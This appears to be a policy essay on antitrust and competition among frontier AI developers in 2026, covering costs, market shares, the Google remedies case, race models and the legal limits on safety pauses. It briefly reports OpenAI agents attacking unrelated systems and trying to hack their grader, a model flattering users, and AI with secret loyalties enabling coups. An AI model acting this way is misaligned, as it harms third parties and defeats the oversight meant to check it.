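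The $5 million figure leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett 2026) cites industry estimates of about $500 million for development and infrastructure. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also omits research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. But that lower cost applies only to reproducing an old model, and a company that wants to stay six months behind the leading companies has to keep paying for new research.

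Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments. Too much training on users' preferences can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began flattering people. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again if models have to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, by guiding real people through them.

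The market's recent history supports them up to a point. Google invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had more money and computers than anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some time. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for its o3 model. That August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. A customer's bill may fall by less than that, because newer models often write much more text while working on a problem.

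### What customers and accounts show in 2026

If followers held the leaders in check, many customers would switch to them. The best open models are now Chinese and remain some months behind the leaders. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites MIT and Georgia Tech research that found closed models accounted for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings attributes this to the cost of switching. Customers may also think a lead of a few months is worth paying for. Either way, followers put less pressure on prices than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

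Competition also varies by type of customer. ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2025, according to figures Barnett cites, while businesses divided their spending on models much more evenly among developers. Software companies compare prices and test several models, which most people using a chatbot at home have less reason to do.

New companies can still enter the market. DeepSeek and xAI both started in 2023 and had competitive models within about two years, but both had wealthy backers, a hedge fund for DeepSeek and Elon Musk for xAI.

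Anthropic's finances offer evidence both for and against a tendency to monopoly. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. A company founded in 2021 could hardly have grown that fast in a market closed to newcomers. The same filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of that money will pay for answering customers' queries, which the simple model treats as a cost that varies with demand. If Anthropic owes the money regardless of demand, it is in effect a fixed cost, and the company needs a very large share of a very large market to cover it.

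### Could a lead compound?

AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' own research, which could weaken the argument about followers. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. If its rival never gets a similar tool, after a year the gap equals 18 months of work at the old pace. If the rival builds one six months after the leader, the gap grows to 12 months of work and then stops growing. Because the rival now works twice as fast, it is still six months behind on the calendar. A lead keeps growing indefinitely only if followers cannot build, rent or copy the tools that produced it.

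Keeping the best models in-house would make all three harder. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Rivals cannot rent such a model or train on its answers. They can still hire the people who made it and learn from published research, and the owner gives up sales that would pay for the next model. But an antitrust agency could learn nothing from market shares and prices about a model that is not for sale. A nondiscrimination rule would probably not help either, because a company that withholds its best model from every customer is treating them all alike.

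### What a crash would do

Strong competition can lead to concentration if companies earn too little to survive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, compared AI companies to airlines in Fortune (2026), since airlines have high costs, intense competition and thin margins. Goldstein and Salib also cite airlines, as a business that looks like a natural monopoly but isn't one. Their example is less reassuring than they intend, because after repeated bankruptcies and mergers, four carriers now fly most domestic passengers in the United States.

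After the panic of 1893, bankers led by J.P. Morgan combined many bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a similar crash in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The AI Now Institute points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could cover several bad years in AI with income from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income to fall back on. But even the larger companies are financially stretched. In Senate testimony, West (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $700 billion for the year, and cited a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that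 in cash.

Merger law would offer limited protection in a crash. American courts recognise a "failing firm" defence, which lets a company buy a competitor that would otherwise go out of business, provided there is no other buyer less harmful to competition. When a developer needs tens of billions of dollars a year, there may be no such buyer.

A crash could also help newcomers. The economist Brad DeLong's newsletter raises the possibility that it would leave behind cheap models, useful open-source code and usable clusters of chips. Marcus doubts the chips would be much help, because most lose their value as better ones appear, whereas railway track stayed useful for decades. Open models would remain available after the companies that made them had failed, and Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* treats them as a possible counterweight to consolidation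 if regulation supports them.

### Should a regulator set prices and quality?

Goldstein and Salib would leave the developers alone for now even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. They read that work as showing that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. They suggest that about four leaders, with followers close behind, might be near the best arrangement, but they offer no measurement showing that four is better than three or eight.

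Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to government control of prices and quality. Under traditional utility regulation, officials accept one dominant supplier and decide what it must provide and what it may charge. To do this, they need some idea of what a good product will look like in a few years, and leading AI researchers disagree about that. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make expensive bets, most of which will fail. A price cap would be outdated within months, since a fair price for o3 in the spring of 2025 would have been far too high for GPT-5 in August.

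This objection applies to the rules that Vipra and Korinek suggest, but hardly at all to Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule, which would let developers decide how high to set their prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that remedies meant to increase competition are consistent with their analysis, though they doubt that a public option would achieve much against so much private money. They also leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument and describe those markets as substantially more concentrated than the market for models, so the case for regulating the cloud is largely unaffected.

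### Partnerships as a way in

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends the investments that the FTC studied. OpenAI knew how to build models, and Microsoft had the money and data centres. Barnett argues that without such a partner, OpenAI might have remained an obscure start-up, and Google might have faced no serious challenge. Venture capitalists were unlikely to risk so much money on a company with no working business model. If regulators obstruct these deals, the large platforms will build the models themselves.

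He also thinks regulators exaggerate how exclusive the deals are. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in January 2025 and its right of first refusal in October. OpenAI has bought computing power from CoreWeave, Oracle and Google, and has offered business customers lower prices than Microsoft charges for competing products. By his count, 13 large technology firms invested in 648 AI companies between July 2019 and December 2025, mostly in applications and tools.

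Barnett also disputes the idea that a dominant supplier gains by entering its customers' business. Suppose one company makes all the machines for producing shoes. It can already charge shoemakers as much as they will pay, so forcing them to buy its leather as well earns it nothing extra. He accepts an exception where the supplier wants to shut out a threat. Microsoft, for example, gave away its web browser and restricted how Netscape could distribute its browser, which might have weakened Windows. A cloud company with its own models may have a similar motive, since an independent developer can become a direct competitor, as OpenAI has to Google's search engine.

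Barnett's argument is strongest for the early years, when few others would have invested. But an investment that helps a company enter a market can still weaken competition later, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that these shareholdings create only the appearance of competition. Microsoft also loosened its terms while authorities in several countries were examining them, so OpenAI's present freedom may be partly due to the scrutiny that Barnett considers premature. His account of costs is also hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib's. If entry requires the backing of a technology giant, low-cost followers are a weaker check on the leaders than Goldstein and Salib believe.

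### Scale, China and "Little Tech"

Large companies and their defenders say that size itself speeds up research. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, Jamison (2026) calls the warning that a few dominant firms will stifle innovation "mostly wrong". Technology executives also say that a break-up would help China. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which a press photographer captured, included this argument against breaking up Facebook.

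Frontier training needs enormous resources, and splitting one company's chips between two successors could slow both. But China's record does not show that a country needs a single national champion. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers compete with one another, and they came close to the American leaders with fewer advanced chips.

Start-ups and their investors often oppose both the large companies and the regulators. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and many small companies, calls its programme the "Little Tech Agenda". Its founders fear that licences and safety rules will protect the incumbents that can afford to comply. The economics support this worry, because compliance is another fixed cost. A $20 million licensing process would be a negligible expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. The same objection applies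 to Jayapal's charter plan. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, makes a related complaint from the right, that big business originated the rules.

Little Tech does not always oppose antitrust enforcement. Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that large AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can but should not get a government-protected cartel. His firm has also complained about agencies that stop large companies from buying start-ups, since such sales are one of the main ways its investments pay off. Y Combinator supported enforcement more strongly in 2025, when it urged the judge in the Google search case to open Google's data to newcomers. It argued that Google's dominance had discouraged investment in start-ups that might challenge the company.

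### The Google search ruling

That case shows how a court is likely to treat a request to break up an AI company. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser immediately and possibly the Android operating system later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

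On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of either Chrome or Android. He wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints, Fortune (2025) reported. Value The Markets' *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case* quotes him calling a Chrome sale "a poor fit for this case" because the government had not proved that Chrome was essential to the monopoly. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to PCMag's *Google Gets to Keep Chrome*.

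Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal is not exclusive.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Investors had once avoided start-ups that competed with Google in search, but now they were putting billions into chatbots that might replace it. He took this as a reason for humility about intervening in the market. The ban on exclusive deals also covers Google's Gemini assistant, because he wanted to keep the company from using the same tactics again. The data-sharing order may help other chatbots, which rely on search engines for fresh information, as the consultancy FGS Global notes.

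The main lesson for AI companies is that a government that wanted OpenAI to sell ChatGPT would have to prove both a violation and that the violation accounted for ChatGPT's position. A defendant could also use Mehta's reasoning to argue that a court should wait because AI is changing rapidly. But the court was ruling on Google search and did not have to decide whether the AI market is competitive, and the chatbots that reassured Mehta include Google's own.

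A federal judge in Virginia later refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered the company to open it to competitors instead. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts this as the third failure in three attempts by American agencies to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

Both sides have appealed the search ruling. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October Google asked the court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly requested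 a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

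## Whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous

Antitrust lawyers usually see a new competitor as a good thing. Some researchers who worry about AI accidents are less sure, because a developer that fears losing to a rival has less reason to spend months testing a model before release. If they are right, a break-up could lower prices and still make a disaster more likely. Other researchers fear instead that one or two developers will become too powerful for anyone to check.

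### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the first fear mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

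A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With n teams, it depends on what they know:

- If no team knows even its own capability, all choose s = μ/(ne).
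- If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. With a margin of Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, because any more care would tempt the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake.

In each case s stops at 1. Setting μ = 1 and e = 0.5 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
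|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a race more dangerous. They were surprised to find that giving teams more information can too, because teams that don't know a race is close can't respond by taking less care. But in the table, teams that know everything are more careful than teams that know only their own capability, so more information does not always increase the danger. An extra team can also reduce the danger slightly if the teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more care and still win.

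The model supports the worry about a break-up, but it cannot show how large the effect would be, because the percentages depend on invented values for μ and e. It also assumes one race with one winner. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and a company whose system causes harm can lose customers or face lawsuits. Competitors are also some months behind the leader, so coming first is worth less than in the model.

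### How rivals can make each other safer

Competition can also reward companies for acting responsibly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also real.

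Rivals can also inspect each other's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists this as one of several kinds of cooperation. A lone developer would have no equally capable company to test its models, and any flaw its own staff missed would reach everyone who used them.

### The danger of a single project

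Some writers had proposed that the United States merge its leading developers into one project to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, considered this extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Hadshar and Davidson were unsure how merging Western AI projects into one would affect racing. It would end the race between Western companies, but it might also alarm China into moving faster. They were also unsure about the effect on security, since a single project would be easier to guard but more attractive to spies. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because no other Western developer would have comparable systems to compete with the merged project or resist it, so they tentatively opposed the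 merger.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a developer's power could become political power. People who seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but AI systems could replace many of them. The paper describes AI workers loyal to one leader, systems whose secret loyalties persist when other institutions adopt them, and a small group with sole access to the best capabilities. One remedy it proposes is to give several independent groups access to those capabilities.

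Having several developers helps with the third danger, as long as the others are close behind the leader. It helps less with secret loyalties, which any developer could build into a model it sells to a government. Even ten developers would be a poor safeguard if one of them kept a much stronger model to itself.

Each of the two fears is strongest at a different number of developers. Going from three developers to one would remove every outside check, while going from four to eight would add competitive pressure but might add little protection against a coup. Most break-up proposals are closer to the second case. Nobody has measured how many developers would best balance the two risks.

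### What rivals may lawfully agree

Developers could try to keep the benefits of competition and still agree to be careful. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, was the first full study of whether competition law allows AI developers to cooperate in this way. It examined various proposals, mainly under EU competition law, and concluded that developers could design most of them to comply. EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

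American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their effects on competition, a test called the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the challenger can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, and treat them as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group.

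A promise to delay a model looks much like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

| What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
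|---|---|
| Share safety research or test results | Usually low, unless they also reveal prices or release plans |
| Each decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause | Higher, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
| Agree directly to pause together | Highest, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |

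Companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another to pause. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement between them, so the more effective a pause is, the harder it is to defend under antitrust law.

An agreement between AI companies to pause development might violate antitrust law even if they could prove it would prevent a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not doubt that bad engineering can kill people, but it held that Congress had chosen competition and that an industry could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that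 competition itself was dangerous.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But harm to third parties is not unique to AI, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, for instance because customers will not buy AI agents without a common safety standard. That argument supports an agreement on a standard better than an agreement to pause.

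Sharing safety research is easier to defend, and it already happens. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing arrangement in March 2025. It is harder to decide which test results to share, because a dangerous-capability test can reveal how close a competitor is to releasing a new model. In the race model, knowing this can make teams less careful. Developers therefore have both legal and safety reasons to share their methods but not their release schedules.

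### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC had already withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to issue new ones, according to a former FTC general counsel's submission published by the Mercatus Center. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

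Amodei asked for much more than that in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in one recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

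Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging". He asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

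Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting on common safety requirements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman's position is sound for safety tests and shared research, but much riskier if the talks cover how fast each company will improve its models.

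FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the administration's first public reaction on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion, and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the remaining companies coordinate. This is a good objection to combining the two, but it does not settle whether a narrow exemption without new barriers would do harm.

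Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Congress was still arguing over other parts of the bill in mid-November. An exemption limited to threat information, like the one Banks and Schiff backed, would not cover a joint slowdown in any case.

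On 18 September four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. The subscribers want triple damages, an order stopping the alleged conduct and a jury trial, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

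The complaint cites public statements and press reports but no leaked documents. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask the government for permission.

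The suit is at an early stage and has weaknesses. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and four executives can praise the same proposal without having agreed to anything. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, depending on what the companies discussed.

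President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation. Instead, on 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

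The administration has also accused the companies of "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had described his waiver as narrow. The exemption's breadth matters because letting companies talk about safety is much less dangerous to competition than letting them agree on when to release products.

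By 30 November Amodei was asking Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules to pace development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic made that decision alone, so it needed no waiver.

### Talks without an exemption

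Some critics of the exemption still agree that a race for market share is dangerous. One is Dave Karpf, who studies the writing of technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A pause that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader most, regardless of why the leader wanted it.

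Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute call the request for an exemption "a ruse". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) offers a plan for structuring safety talks without one until Washington provides better leadership. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is friendlier to the companies but reaches a similar view of the law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

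The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, gives a wider range of legal opinion on how the law should treat competing developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, objected to letting agencies weigh harm to competition against other benefits at all.

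The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself. Its summary quotes them anonymously and doesn't count their answers, so it is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many specialists hold each view. Still, its experts resist an exemption, and so do the Open Markets writers, who usually disagree with business lobbies.

Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would reassure developers about the department, but neither a letter nor any waiver that an agency could issue by itself would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who filed *Buist*. Only Congress can rule out such suits. It could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, according to an article in Lawfare.

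### How the remedies would affect a slowdown

A regulator could avoid most of this trouble. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, each company would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. A licensing agency like the one in Jayapal's charter plan could have the power to require this. Traditional utility regulation would not be enough, because its main purpose is to keep a service running and open to everyone. A duty to serve would need an exception for models that are too dangerous to release.

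An American order would not bind developers in China, and a pact between the leading American companies would not bind fast followers anywhere. Either measure could delay progress at the frontier only until those followers caught up, unless they slowed down too. But a regulator could at least cover every developer in the United States, including companies that would never join a voluntary pact.

The effect of a break-up depends on where the government splits the companies. Splitting each developer in two would add parties to any agreement between them. Going from four developers to eight, for example, would raise the number of pairs that have to trust each other from six to 28. A common auditor would make compliance easier to check, but it would still have twice as many companies to inspect.

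Separating cloud computing from model development could change how hard existing developers race, even though it would not add any new ones. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, it loses less if Anthropic wins. Making Google sell its shares would remove a conflict of interest that worries antitrust lawyers, but it would also increase enmity, which in the race model is how much a developer loses when a rival wins.
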